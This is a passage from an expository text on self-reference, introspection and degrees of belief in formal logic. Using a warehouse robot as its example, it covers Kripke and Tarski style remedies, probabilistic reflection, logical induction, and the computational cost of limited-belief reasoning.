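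For belief, a designer could start with the sentences about parcels and shelves, each of which the robot either believes or does not. The first pass makes Bel(On(7, A)) false, since the robot does not believe that parcel 7 is on shelf A. Then ¬Bel(On(7, A)) is true, and in the next pass so is Bel(¬Bel(On(7, A))). This gives the robot full introspection for every sentence whose value ultimately depends on facts about parcels. Kripke calls such sentences grounded.

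Bel(β) and β can each get a value only after the other has one, so neither ever gets one. "I believe this sentence" gets no value either, although both yes and no would be consistent, as they were for the store with Lp → p. When the worker asks about the knower sentence, the robot should say, "That question has no yes-or-no answer."

The robot loses some ordinary logic in exchange. "Either I believe β or I do not" has no truth value, because neither half has one. So the robot can no longer assert that, for every sentence, it either believes it or doesn't. Bolander avoids this loss by using the third truth value only as a step in consistency proofs, while the robot reasons with two.

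If the robot adds, "β has no value, so I do not believe it," the second half of its explanation is ¬Bel(β). This is equivalent to β, so the robot has asserted the sentence it said had no value. A reporting program outside the language must therefore supply the remark that β has no value, and the remark must not enter the belief store as a sentence about Bel.

### Levels of language and levels of time

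Alfred Tarski had already shown that truth for a language with arithmetic must be defined in another language. Suppose such a language had its own predicate True, for which True(p) ↔ p held for every sentence p. The diagonal lemma would supply a sentence λ equivalent to ¬True(λ), so True(λ) ↔ ¬True(λ) would follow, a contradiction. Tarski's result also limits the statement "some of my beliefs are false". To express it, even a robot with a harmless belief predicate needs a notion of falsehood, and that notion cannot cover the robot's whole language.

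Tarski's solution was to discuss the truth of sentences in one language in another, richer language. A designer can divide sentences about belief into levels in the same way. Sentences about parcels are at level 0. The predicate Bel₁ applies to sentences at level 0, and sentences that contain Bel₁ are at level 1. Bel₂ applies to sentences up to level 1, and so on.

The knower sentence must now specify a level of belief. The sentence "I do not believe₁ this sentence" contains Bel₁, so it is at level 1. Bel₁ covers only sentences at level 0, so the robot does not believe₁ it. The sentence is therefore true, and the robot can believe₂ it without contradiction. The robot answers the worker, "At level 1, no; at level 2, yes." Of all the remedies, only this one gives a definite, correct answer and lets the robot recognise that the sentence is true.

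The drawback is that every statement about belief needs a level number, and no statement covers all levels at once. "Some of my beliefs are false" becomes "some of my level-1 beliefs are false". To include its level-2 beliefs, the robot has to make the statement at level 3. Workers don't number their words, so the program that translates their questions has to choose a level.

The numbers can be times. Perlis suggests that an agent can at best look back on the whole of itself as it was at some earlier moment, and says that a hierarchy of theories, each describing the previous one as it was, deserves attention. Suppose the robot may form beliefs about the state of its store at a given time only after that time has passed. At 10:01 it can record, "At 10:00 my store contained no sentence about the striped block." A program can check this record against a saved copy of the store, and the record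 remains true even though the store now contains such a sentence.

If the worker's sentence is "At 10:00 the robot does not believe this sentence", the robot can reply at 10:01, "I did not believe it then, and I do now." To answer a question about what it believes at the present moment, the robot has to wait until that moment is over.

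## Reporting degrees of belief

Suppose the warehouse robot has kept records for a few months and now gives its three possible situations different weights: 0.8 for "parcel 7 is on A and fragile", 0.05 for "on B and fragile", and 0.15 for "on B and not fragile". The robot's probability for a sentence is the total weight of the situations in which that sentence is true. So it gives 0.8 to "parcel 7 is on shelf A", 0.85 to "parcel 7 is fragile", and 1 to "parcel 8 is fragile". Logicians call probabilities *coherent* if some weighting of the possible situations produces them. A coherent system gives probability 1 to everything it can derive and 0 to every contradiction.

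A robot with degrees of belief can answer "Do you believe that parcel 7 is on shelf A?" only after somebody chooses a threshold. If it gives that sentence 0.8 and the threshold is 0.75, it says yes. But if it gives 0.8 to each of two unrelated sentences, it gives only 0.64 to both being true, so it would believe each sentence but not the two together. It is better to ask for the number. A worker who hears "0.8 for A and 0.2 for B" also knows where to look first, unlike one who hears "I do not know where it is".

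A program outside the store can read the number and print it exactly. It is harder to determine what the robot itself can believe about its probabilities. It needs such beliefs to use a rule like "if my probability for a parcel's location is below 0.9, check before sending a driver". To state the rule for all parcels and all sentences about them, the designer adds a symbol P for the robot's own probabilities. Like the belief predicate, P takes the names of sentences as arguments, and the diagonal lemma applies to P if the store contains arithmetic.

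### A sentence about its own probability

The lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "my probability for G is below 0.8":

G ↔ P(G) < 0.8.

Suppose the robot is coherent and always certain of its exact probabilities. If it gives a sentence 0.5, it gives probability 1 to the statement that it does so. Then no probability for G works:

| The robot gives G | So it is certain that | So it must give G |
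|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | its probability for G is 0.5, and G is true | 1 |
| 0.8 | its probability for G is 0.8, and G is false | 0 |
| 0.9 | its probability for G is 0.9, and G is false | 0 |

Any value below 0.8 leads to 1, and any other value leads to 0. Better access to its own memory would not help the robot, because becoming certain of the number changes what the number should be.

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) show that a requirement much weaker than certainty about every exact value causes a contradiction. Their basic theory contains arithmetic, the usual laws of probability for finitely many sentences, and a rule that lets the theory conclude that a sentence has probability 1 once it has proved that sentence. They then add a probabilistic version of positive introspection that covers only complete certainty: if p has probability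 1, then "p has probability 1" also has probability 1.

The enlarged theory is inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

1. The theory proves "if λ has probability 1, then λ is false". By the rule, this sentence has probability 1.
2. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the added principle, "λ has probability 1" has probability 1 too. Together with step 1, this gives "λ is false" probability 1, so λ has probability 0 as well as 1.
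3. That is impossible, so λ does not have probability 1. But this is what λ amounts to, so the theory has proved λ.
4. By the rule, λ has probability 1, which contradicts step 3.

This is the knower argument with "has probability 1" in place of "is believed". The theory does not assume that whatever has probability 1 is true. Cieśliński and colleagues reject that assumption because it seems natural to be certain of a simple observation even though it could have turned out otherwise.

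Negative introspection fails in the same way, because adding "if p has a probability below 1, it is certain that it does" makes the theory inconsistent. No consistent extension of the theory can prove, for every p, "if I can derive p, I give p probability 1" either. The robot can follow this as a rule, one derivation at a time, but if it could prove the general statement, it could also prove its own consistency.

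Cieśliński and colleagues show that they can still consistently add one introspection principle: "if I am certain that I am certain of p, then I am certain of p". A robot with this principle is never wrong when it is certain that it is certain of something, but the principle does not guarantee that whenever the robot is certain of something, it is also certain that it is certain.

Step 4 applies the rule to a conclusion that depends on the added principle, and this is valid only if the principle is an axiom. The proof therefore does not show whether a system's probabilities could satisfy the principle without the system taking it as an axiom.

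### Certain of every interval

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed such a principle in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft that came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own "subjective probability" function.

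They replaced certainty about exact values with certainty about intervals. The *probabilistic reflection principle* applies to every sentence p and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(p) < b, then P(a < P(p) < b) = 1.

The inner P is the symbol in the robot's language, and the other two stand for the robot's actual probabilities. If the robot gives 0.8 to "parcel 7 is on shelf A", it is certain that its probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9. It is equally certain of narrower bounds, such as 0.79 and 0.81, or 0.799999 and 0.800001.

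The principle leaves only one possible probability for G:

- If the robot gave G 0.5, it would be certain that its probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. It would then be certain that G was true and have to give it 1.
- If the robot gave G 0.9, it would be certain that its probability was between 0.85 and 0.95. It would then be certain that G was false and have to give it 0.
- If the robot gives G exactly 0.8, every interval it is certain of extends a little below 0.8 and a little above. It is never certain which side it is on, so no contradiction follows.

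The same argument rules out every other value, so P(G) is exactly 0.8. The online commentary *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains this for thresholds in general. Because G is equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.8", the robot assigns probability 0.8 to P(G) being below 0.8 and probability 0.2 to P(G) being at or above 0.8.

Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), uses a threshold of 30 per cent. If asked for its probability, the system would reply that it is almost exactly 0.3, with about a 30 per cent chance of being slightly lower and a 70 per cent chance of being slightly higher. It would answer with a definite yes if asked whether the probability is above 0.2999.

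The robot can be certain that P(G) lies in every interval around 0.8 and still think it likely that P(G) is below 0.8, because some of the situations it considers possible contain infinitesimals. In these situations, P(G) is less than 0.8, but by less than any ordinary fraction. Axioms in ordinary logic cannot exclude such situations.

These values still differ from the robot's actual probability for G, which is exactly 0.8. G is true only if that probability is below 0.8, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to a false sentence about itself. Its error about the number is smaller than any positive fraction, but that is enough to make it wrong about G.

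A report that includes the end points of its interval is true if the robot gives it any positive probability. One such report is "my probability for p is at least 0.79 and at most 0.81". If the real value were outside that range, the robot would be certain that it was outside, and would give the report zero probability. The guarantee does not cover "below 0.8", because that report leaves out its end point.

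In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the draft's authors agreed that a system of this kind can report that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70 per cent, but not that it is exactly 70 per cent. He would have preferred exact statements but thought the limitation was minor, since he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code either. He is surely right about the warehouse, where a worker deciding which shelf to try first loses nothing if the robot reports "0.80, give or take 0.01".

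The draft presents probabilities as an improvement on Kripke's third value, "undefined", because every sentence gets a probability under the reflection principle. According to the excerpt that MIRI published, Kripke's approach sets no limit on how many sentences stay undefined, and many of them are ordinary statements of interest to anyone studying self-reference.

Catrin Campbell-Moore adapted Kripke's method to probability instead, in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015). The construction uses possible worlds with probabilities attached, which logicians had mostly associated with operators, to interpret a predicate. For some sentences, it settles only that their probability is at least 0 and at most 1. If a worker asked a robot of this kind about such a sentence, the robot could only reply, "Somewhere from 0 to 1." That reply avoids the false precision of a number fixed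 by paradox alone, but it gives the worker no information.

### What the system cannot believe about itself

A robot can satisfy the reflection principle without believing that it does. The *Walkthrough* reports that a contradiction follows if the robot assigns probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle. Later work showed that any positive probability leads to a contradiction if the statement also includes the claim that the robot is coherent.

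Let E be the robot's sentence "I am coherent, and the reflection principle holds for all my probabilities". Let H be a sentence equivalent to "if E, then my probability for H is below 1". Suppose the robot is coherent and satisfies the principle.

1. Suppose that E is true and P(H) is below 1. By the principle, the robot is certain that P(H) is below 1. H follows from that, so a coherent robot is certain of H, and P(H) is 1 after all. So if E is true, P(H) is 1.
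2. If E and H were both true, P(H) would be below 1. By step 1, they cannot both be true. The robot can derive this, so it gives "E and H" probability 0.
3. H is an if-then sentence, so it is true whenever E is false. Therefore P(H) = 1 − P(E).
4. Now suppose the robot gives E a positive probability. Then P(H) is below 1. By the principle, which does hold for the robot, it is certain that P(H) is below 1. So it is certain of H, and P(H) is 1, which is a contradiction.

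So the robot must give E probability 0, although E is true. It can report each of its probabilities to a millionth, yet it is certain that the general description of how it does this is wrong. Smullyan's visitor got into trouble because she believed she was never mistaken. The robot avoids that trouble only by being certain that it is either incoherent or an exception to the principle. A worker deciding whether to trust the robot's interval reports would do better to check the designer's proof than to ask the robot.

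### No program can compute these probabilities

The proof that such probabilities exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. For each coherent assignment, the proof lists every true statement of the form "P(p) is between a and b" about it, then collects all the coherent assignments that are certain of everything on that list. This collection is never empty, because the list describes a possible assignment and so cannot contradict itself. The theorem then shows that some assignment belongs to its own collection. That assignment is certain of everything on its own list, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

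The theorem does not show how to compute the assignment. In 2013, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* listed this among the unfinished work, as the group had shown only that something like such an assignment should exist.

No program can compute an assignment of probabilities that satisfies the reflection principle for a store that contains arithmetic. This follows from a proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026). The proof covers any assignment that gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and, when two sentences exclude each other, gives their disjunction the sum of their probabilities. No program can calculate such an assignment exactly or approximate it to whatever precision is requested. Every assignment that satisfies the reflection principle has both properties, because its probabilities are coherent.

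The proof is by contradiction. If a program could compute the probabilities, another program could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, each time selecting either the sentence or its negation so that the selected sentences have a positive probability of all being true. At least one of the two options always works, and the program can find one by calculating both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0. The selected sentences would form a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and leaves no sentence undecided. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can list such a theory, so no program can compute the probabilities.

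Mercier and colleagues do find assignments that a program can compute *in the limit*, meaning that it produces a series of estimates that approach the right probability. But no one can tell at any stage how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They consider such an assignment no more useful to finite beings than one that arithmetic cannot define at all.

They end by looking for a computable assignment that learns from logic without knowing every theorem. An algorithm published ten years earlier partly achieves this, because it is incoherent on every day and becomes coherent only in the limit.

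### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the problem that ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about logic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of "1 + 1 = 2", even if nobody has calculated it.

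The warehouse robot has the same kind of uncertainty when a calculation takes too long. Suppose it has a packing program and an endless numbered series of test loads. "The packing program fits load 5,000 into one van" is already true or false, because the program and the load are fixed. But running the program on that load might take a week, and the robot needs an estimate today.

A *logical inductor* assigns new probabilities to sentences every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.6 means that the share can be bought or sold for 60 cents. The buyers and sellers are programs that use the prices to compute their trades.

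A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some limit. Which winnings and losses are possible on a given day depends on what the theorem prover has proved by then. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

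The algorithm that meets this criterion has three parts:

- One part keeps each trader within a budget, so that it cannot run up unlimited losses.
- Another part combines the efficient traders into a single big trader, adding a new one to the mixture every day and giving later ones less weight.
- The last part sets the day's prices so that the big trader gains almost nothing on that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true. On day n the gain is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars.

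Suitable prices always exist, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Unlike the proof of the reflection principle, this proof gives a method for finding them. The big trader trades in only finitely many sentences on any one day, and the prices only have to be nearly right, so the program can try one list of fractions after another until one works.

If some efficient trader could exploit the market, the big trader could too. The big trader's total gains stay below one dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

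### How an inductor learns about its own prices

The prices are the output of a program, so the inductor can have prices for sentences about its own prices. Take the question "Is my probability today that the packing program fits load n into one van between 0.7 and 0.9?", and ask it on day n for every n. The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues covers any series of questions that a program can write down efficiently. For this one, it works as follows:

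- Choose a margin for each day, such as 1/n, that shrinks towards zero.
- If the real probability is inside the interval by more than the margin, the inductor's probability for "yes" is close to 1.
- If it is outside by more than the margin, the probability for "yes" is close to 0.
- The remaining error shrinks to zero as n grows.

Trading explains why the inductor gets these answers right. Suppose that on many days the load sentence costs 80 cents, while a share in "today's price is between 70 and 90 cents" costs only 60. A trader who sees the 80-cent price can buy the 60-cent share, which will be worth a dollar when the theorem prover eventually works out that day's prices. If this opportunity kept coming back, the trader would exploit the market.

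The theorem needs the margin because traders' orders must change gradually as prices change, so no trader can buy at 70.0001 cents and stop abruptly at 70. Without this restriction, there might be no prices that satisfy the big trader. As with the reflection principle, the system's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate to within a small interval, but here the interval has a definite width on each day.

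The inductor can also price a dated version of G for each day n: "my probability for this sentence on day n is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its probabilities for these sentences approach 0.8. If the price on day n were clearly below 80 cents, the share would pay a dollar, so traders would buy. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, the share would be worthless, so they would sell. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

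They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. Becoming confident in the claim would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true.

Under the reflection principle, G has probability exactly 0.8 and is false. The inductor's price is an ordinary fraction that is slightly under 0.8 on some days and not on others, so some of the dated sentences are true and some are false. Over time, the share of true ones repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 80 per cent, so a probability near 0.8 is a fair description of a sentence from this series.

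A day later, anyone with enough computing power can recalculate yesterday's price to as many decimal places as necessary, which removes the uncertainty. So Perlis's advice to look back at an earlier self also works for probabilities. The question "What was your probability for that sentence yesterday?" has an exact answer that the robot can safely believe.

### Trusting later beliefs

By Löb's theorem, a system that relies on proof can prove "if I can prove p, then p" only when it can already prove p. A logical inductor can trust itself much more widely. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a sentence a probability above 0.95, it would now give that sentence a probability of at least about 0.95, even if its probability before learning this was low.

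Trusting one's later beliefs is a stronger property than expecting no change on average. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a reasoner that gives a sentence probability 0.5 and expects to learn tomorrow whether it is true. The reasoner expects to then give the sentence probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The probability it expects to give tomorrow is 0.5 on average, the same as today, but it does not trust its later beliefs at all.

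Self-trust needs an exception for paradoxical sentences such as "tomorrow I will give this sentence less than 0.5". If the inductor is given that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude today that the sentence is false. Its judgment today is then better than tomorrow's, because it has tomorrow's exact probability. If it is given only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it would answer roughly 0.5. The theorem therefore gives the inductor only imprecise information about its later probabilities.

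### Consistent for as long as anyone will look

If its theory is consistent, a logical inductor also becomes confident that proofs of bounded length won't lead to a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof with f(n) or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this alone would be easy to achieve, because a program could assume that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But the inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If a series of them can be generated efficiently, it learns to doubt their consistency on time, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

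A theory with arithmetic that proves only truths cannot, however, prove or refute that it is consistent without any limit on proof length. The inductor's probability for such an undecided sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The limit cannot be 0 because a trader with one dollar could buy a share in the sentence when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar, and each share might pay a dollar as long as nobody refutes the sentence. The same argument with the negation shows that the limit cannot be 1. The criterion does not guarantee that the limit is high.

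The robot can use this to report what it does not believe. Suppose again that its store T includes arithmetic, so T cannot prove that there is no derivation of "parcel 7 is on shelf A". If a search never succeeds, an inductor built on T learns to expect that it will not succeed within f(n) steps, and can do so long before anyone could run the search that far. The robot might then reply, "I am 99.9 per cent sure that a search of a billion billion steps would find no derivation." The inductor's probability for "there is no derivation of any length" may fluctuate from day to day, but in the long run it settles below 1.

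### When the guarantees take effect

These theorems all describe long-run behavior. A logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its probabilities on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every probability on day 23 to 0. On that day, a robot with those beliefs would give probability 0 to both "parcel 8 is fragile" and "my probability for that is below 0.5", although the second statement would be true. The introspection theorem would still hold, because the errors only have to shrink eventually.

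Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the inductor will answer a particular self-query correctly on a particular day, since that depends on whether it has already learned how the question relates to its own prices. The theorem guarantees that the errors go to zero but does not give a rate.

Better engineering cannot produce a general schedule, meaning a program that gives, for every sentence and margin of error, a day after which the sentence's probability will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. A designer with such a program could decide whether any sentence p is a theorem by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of p. The other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program gives for that margin, on which the probability of p falls short of 1 by more than the margin. If p is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it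 is not, the probability settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide theoremhood for a theory with arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, partly because it uses resources so inefficiently. Even a fast version would not guarantee an accurate report of its own beliefs on any given day. A designer can provide that guarantee by having a separate program read the day's price list and print the number listed for a sentence. The program's reports are exact from the first day, including on day 23, when it prints 0 for every sentence.

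## What an accurate answer costs to compute

A system can print a sentence from its belief store in almost no time, but most questions about its beliefs take more work to answer. *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference* (Morbini and Schubert, 2006) gives some human examples. Most educated people know that Egypt is nearer the equator than Finland. Most don't know that 28 is the sum of its proper divisors, but they could figure it out. Nobody knows or can figure out whether the first player in chess can force a win, although many people know the rules, which settle the question.

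The warehouse robot's questions also differ in how much computation they take. To find out whether a sentence is stored, the robot looks it up in an index, which takes about as long with a million entries as with four. It can report that "parcel 8 is fragile" is derivable once it finds a derivation, and there is one with two steps. To report that it cannot derive "parcel 7 is on shelf A", it has to establish that no derivation of any length exists.

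### Why "no" usually costs more than "yes"

A program that stops at the first derivation it finds may answer yes in a second but take a day to answer no, because it must first exhaust everything it could try. Morbini and Schubert see this as a fundamental flaw in the usual theories of how a reasoner draws conclusions from its own ignorance. Those theories require the reasoner to verify that something does not follow from its beliefs, which can be arbitrarily difficult or even impossible, whereas people notice almost instantly that they do not know something.

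The robot can also answer no by finding one situation that fits the store and in which parcel 7 is not on shelf A. Situation 3 is one, and checking it against the four stored sentences is quick. For a program that works this way, yes takes more computation, because p has to be true in every situation that fits. A good reasoner can run both searches side by side and stop when either succeeds.

With a fixed, finite list of basic facts, one of the two searches always succeeds eventually. In first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is", both may fail. If p does not follow, the only situations that show this may be infinite, and the program may have no way to write one down and check it.

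### How hard the questions are

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a fast program can check, and in coNP if every no answer has such a proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem in one of these classes is *complete* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

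| Question | Difficulty | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does p follow from a store without "for every" and "there is"? | coNP-complete | One counterexample settles a no. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. |
| Can these statements about one agent's beliefs all be true, if the agent has perfect introspection? | NP-complete | A small set of situations is enough to show that they can. |
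| Can these statements about several agents' beliefs about each other all be true? | PSPACE-complete | There may be no short proof of either answer. |
| Does a store that mentions its own beliefs have a stable expansion? | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Even a correct guess takes further entailment tests to confirm. |
| Does p follow from a first-order store? | no program can always decide | Every yes arrives eventually, but a no may never arrive. |

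Perfect introspection makes the single-agent problem easier. If both introspection principles hold, "the robot believes that it believes p" is equivalent to "the robot believes p", so a program can collapse a long chain of such phrases into one. Without negative introspection, a program cannot always do this, and the problem is PSPACE-complete even for one agent, as Richard Ladner showed in 1977 for several logics of this kind. Perfect introspection also doesn't help with "the robot believes that the driver believes that the robot believes p", because two agents are involved. Lakemeyer and Lespérance, in *Efficient Reasoning in Multiagent Epistemic Logics*, cite Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses for the PSPACE result about several agents.

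Georg Gottlob proved the result about stable expansions in 1992. The guess-and-check procedure shows why the problem is hard. If a store applies "I believe" to 20 different sentences, there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to divide them into believed and not believed, and each division needs its own entailment tests.

For first-order stores, the question can be undecidable even without arithmetic. According to *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (Schwering, 2017), the quantifier "there is", equality and two one-argument functions can be enough.

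### Thirty facts and sixty facts

The simplest complete method for a finite list of facts is brute force, which checks every combination of true and false. Each parcel in the warehouse brings three basic facts, so ten parcels bring 30 and twenty bring 60. Suppose a computer checks a billion combinations per second:

| Parcels | Basic facts | Combinations | Brute-force time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 | less than a millionth of a second |
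| 10 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 1 second |
| 20 | 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 36½ years |

These times are for one crude method, and better methods may need far less time. No one knows whether any method is fast in the sense above, and this question is equivalent to the P versus NP problem.

The twenty-parcel question is easy because none of the robot's sentences connects one parcel with another. A question about parcel 7 depends only on that parcel's three facts, so the robot has 8 combinations to check. Even checking all twenty parcels separately would involve only 160 combinations.

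This shortcut assumes that the store is consistent. If the entries for parcel 12 contradicted each other, every sentence would follow from the store, including "parcel 7 is on shelf A". A program that checked only the entries for parcel 7 would not detect this. Schwering built the shortcut into a reasoning program called Limbo, as an operator that means "assuming the knowledge base is consistent". He warns that its answers may be wrong if the assumption is false.

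### Believing less than everything that follows

Philosophers call an agent *logically omniscient* if it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace complaints about assuming logical omniscience to a 1964 review of the book that founded the logic of knowledge. They also cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argued that it makes no sense for such an agent to compute anything, since it would have nothing left to work out.

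If a system is defined as believing everything that follows from its stored beliefs, working out whether it believes a given sentence may take longer than anyone will wait. One remedy is to define belief more narrowly, so that a program can always determine quickly whether the system believes something. The program's reports can then be exact about belief in the narrower sense, although it will sometimes answer "no" for a sentence that does follow from the stored beliefs.

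Levesque (1984) formalized this idea in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*. Implicit belief is derivable belief. Explicit belief, what the agent actually believes, follows weaker rules because Levesque also allows situations in which a sentence is both true and false, or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence only if it is true in every situation that fits its beliefs, including these unusual ones.

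The robot has the stored sentence On(8, A) and the rule that parcel 8 is fragile if it is on A, which means "parcel 8 is not on A, or it is fragile". In an odd situation, "parcel 8 is on A" is both true and false, and "parcel 8 is fragile" is not true. The stored sentence is true in that situation, and so is the rule, because "parcel 8 is not on A" is true. So the robot does not explicitly believe that parcel 8 is fragile.

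The test for explicit belief is fast when the store and the query are lists of *clauses*, meaning basic facts or their negations joined by "or". The robot explicitly believes a query if every clause in it contains some stored clause. For example, it explicitly believes "parcel 8 is on A or parcel 7 is fragile" because the first half is in the store. Its yes and no reports about explicit belief are both exact. But the robot has given up modus ponens, which Lakemeyer and Lespérance call rather drastic. It can store a rule and a fact and still report that it does not believe the obvious conclusion, which few workers would accept.

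### Belief levels

In *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque restored the obvious conclusions and limited the harder ones. They sorted beliefs into numbered levels according to how much reasoning by cases each one takes.

At level 0, the robot may use what it already knows to shorten a clause. It knows that parcel 8 is on A, so it can strike out the first half of "parcel 8 is not on A, or it is fragile" and conclude that parcel 8 is fragile. Writers on the subject describe level 0 as the explicit beliefs, but it includes conclusions reached this way as well as the stored beliefs.

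At level 1, the robot may also make one *case split*. It picks a basic fact, supposes first that it is true and then that it is false, and uses level-0 reasoning in each case. It believes the query at level 1 if the query comes out true in both cases. Level 2 allows another split inside each case, and so on.

Consider the question "Do you believe that parcel 7 is fragile or on shelf B?"

1. At level 0, the store contains "parcel 7 is on A or on B" and "parcel 7 is not on A, or it is fragile". The robot knows neither half of either clause, so it cannot shorten them. The answer is no.
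2. At level 1, the robot splits on "parcel 7 is on A". If this is true, the second clause shortens to "parcel 7 is fragile".
3. If it is false, the first clause shortens to "parcel 7 is on B".
4. The query is true in both cases, so the answer is yes.

| Query | Level 0 | Level 1 | Does it follow from the store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel 8 is fragile | yes | yes | yes |
| Parcel 7 is fragile or on B | no | yes | yes |
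| Parcel 7 is on A | no | no | no |

A yes at any level is also right about derivable belief. A no is right about its own level, but the belief may still be derivable. The two noes in the level-0 column look the same, but only one is right about derivable belief. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, show that if the store contains no "for every" or "there is", raising the level makes no difference once there are as many splits as basic facts. There are six basic facts about the two parcels, so anything about them that the robot does not believe at level 6 is not derivable.

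The wording of a question can also affect its level. In some versions of the logic, a robot that believes "p or q" at level 0 may fail to believe "p or not not q" at the same level. Klassen and colleagues changed the definitions to remove this example, but the level in their logic still depends partly on a sentence's wording. A worker who rewords a question may therefore get a different answer, and both answers can be exact reports of the robot's beliefs.

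### What a level costs

For a quantifier-free store and query of total length n, Schwering's procedure takes time at most proportional to 2ᵏnᵏ⁺² at level k. With n = 1,000, this limit is a million at level 0, two billion at level 1 and four trillion at level 2, ignoring a constant factor. Most questions take much less time. Each further level multiplies the limit by 2n, so a designer would normally choose a small level and keep it.

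Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the user can choose any level. This makes it appear harder than ordinary entailment, even though it allows less reasoning, because the program has to make the best use of a limited number of splits. In one of their examples, two splits are enough if the program begins with the right fact and uses the result to choose the next split, but not if it begins with another fact. The task is like planning a game in which the program picks a fact, an opponent picks its truth value, and the program has to win within k moves.

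With quantifiers, every level is still decidable, even though full entailment is undecidable. The robot can always finish a level-1 search and report the result, but there may be no level at which its answers agree with full entailment on every question.

Schwering tested Limbo on Sudoku puzzles. The program looked for a cell it could fill in at level 0, tried level 1 if there was none, and so on. The table shows the average number of cells per puzzle.

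| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given at the start | 38.0 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Solved at level 0 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Solved at level 1 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Solved at level 2 or higher | none | 0.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Average time | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 4.1 s | 49.5 min |

In Minesweeper, one or two splits also gave most of the benefit. On a 16 × 30 board with 99 mines, Limbo won 1.4 per cent of games at level 0, 37.7 per cent at level 1 and 39.1 per cent at level 2. It won no more games at level 3, but took 4.94 seconds per game instead of 0.64.

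These results support Schwering's hypothesis that a few splits usually suffice, at least in puzzles. They are less encouraging about the accuracy of "no" answers. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the right number for every empty cell follows from the initial clues. In the hard puzzles, about 13 of the 57 empty cells needed at least one split. If asked whether it believed the right number for one of those cells while stuck at level 0, Limbo would have answered no, even though it could derive that number by splitting.

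### Supposing is not believing

Reasoning by cases can make the robot misreport its beliefs. When the robot supposes that parcel 7 is on A, that sentence temporarily joins the ones it reasons from. If the robot then checked whether it believes that parcel 7 is on A, a carelessly written program would find the sentence and answer yes. The same would happen with B in the other case, and the robot would wrongly conclude that it knows where the parcel is.

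Schwering's logic prevents this by keeping suppositions apart from the original store. Inside a case, the robot uses the supposition to answer questions about parcels, but it answers questions about its own beliefs from the original store. Limbo handles beliefs about beliefs using Levesque's method of working from the innermost belief outward, with a level attached to each one. The running-time limit then rises to 2ᵏnᵏ⁺³.

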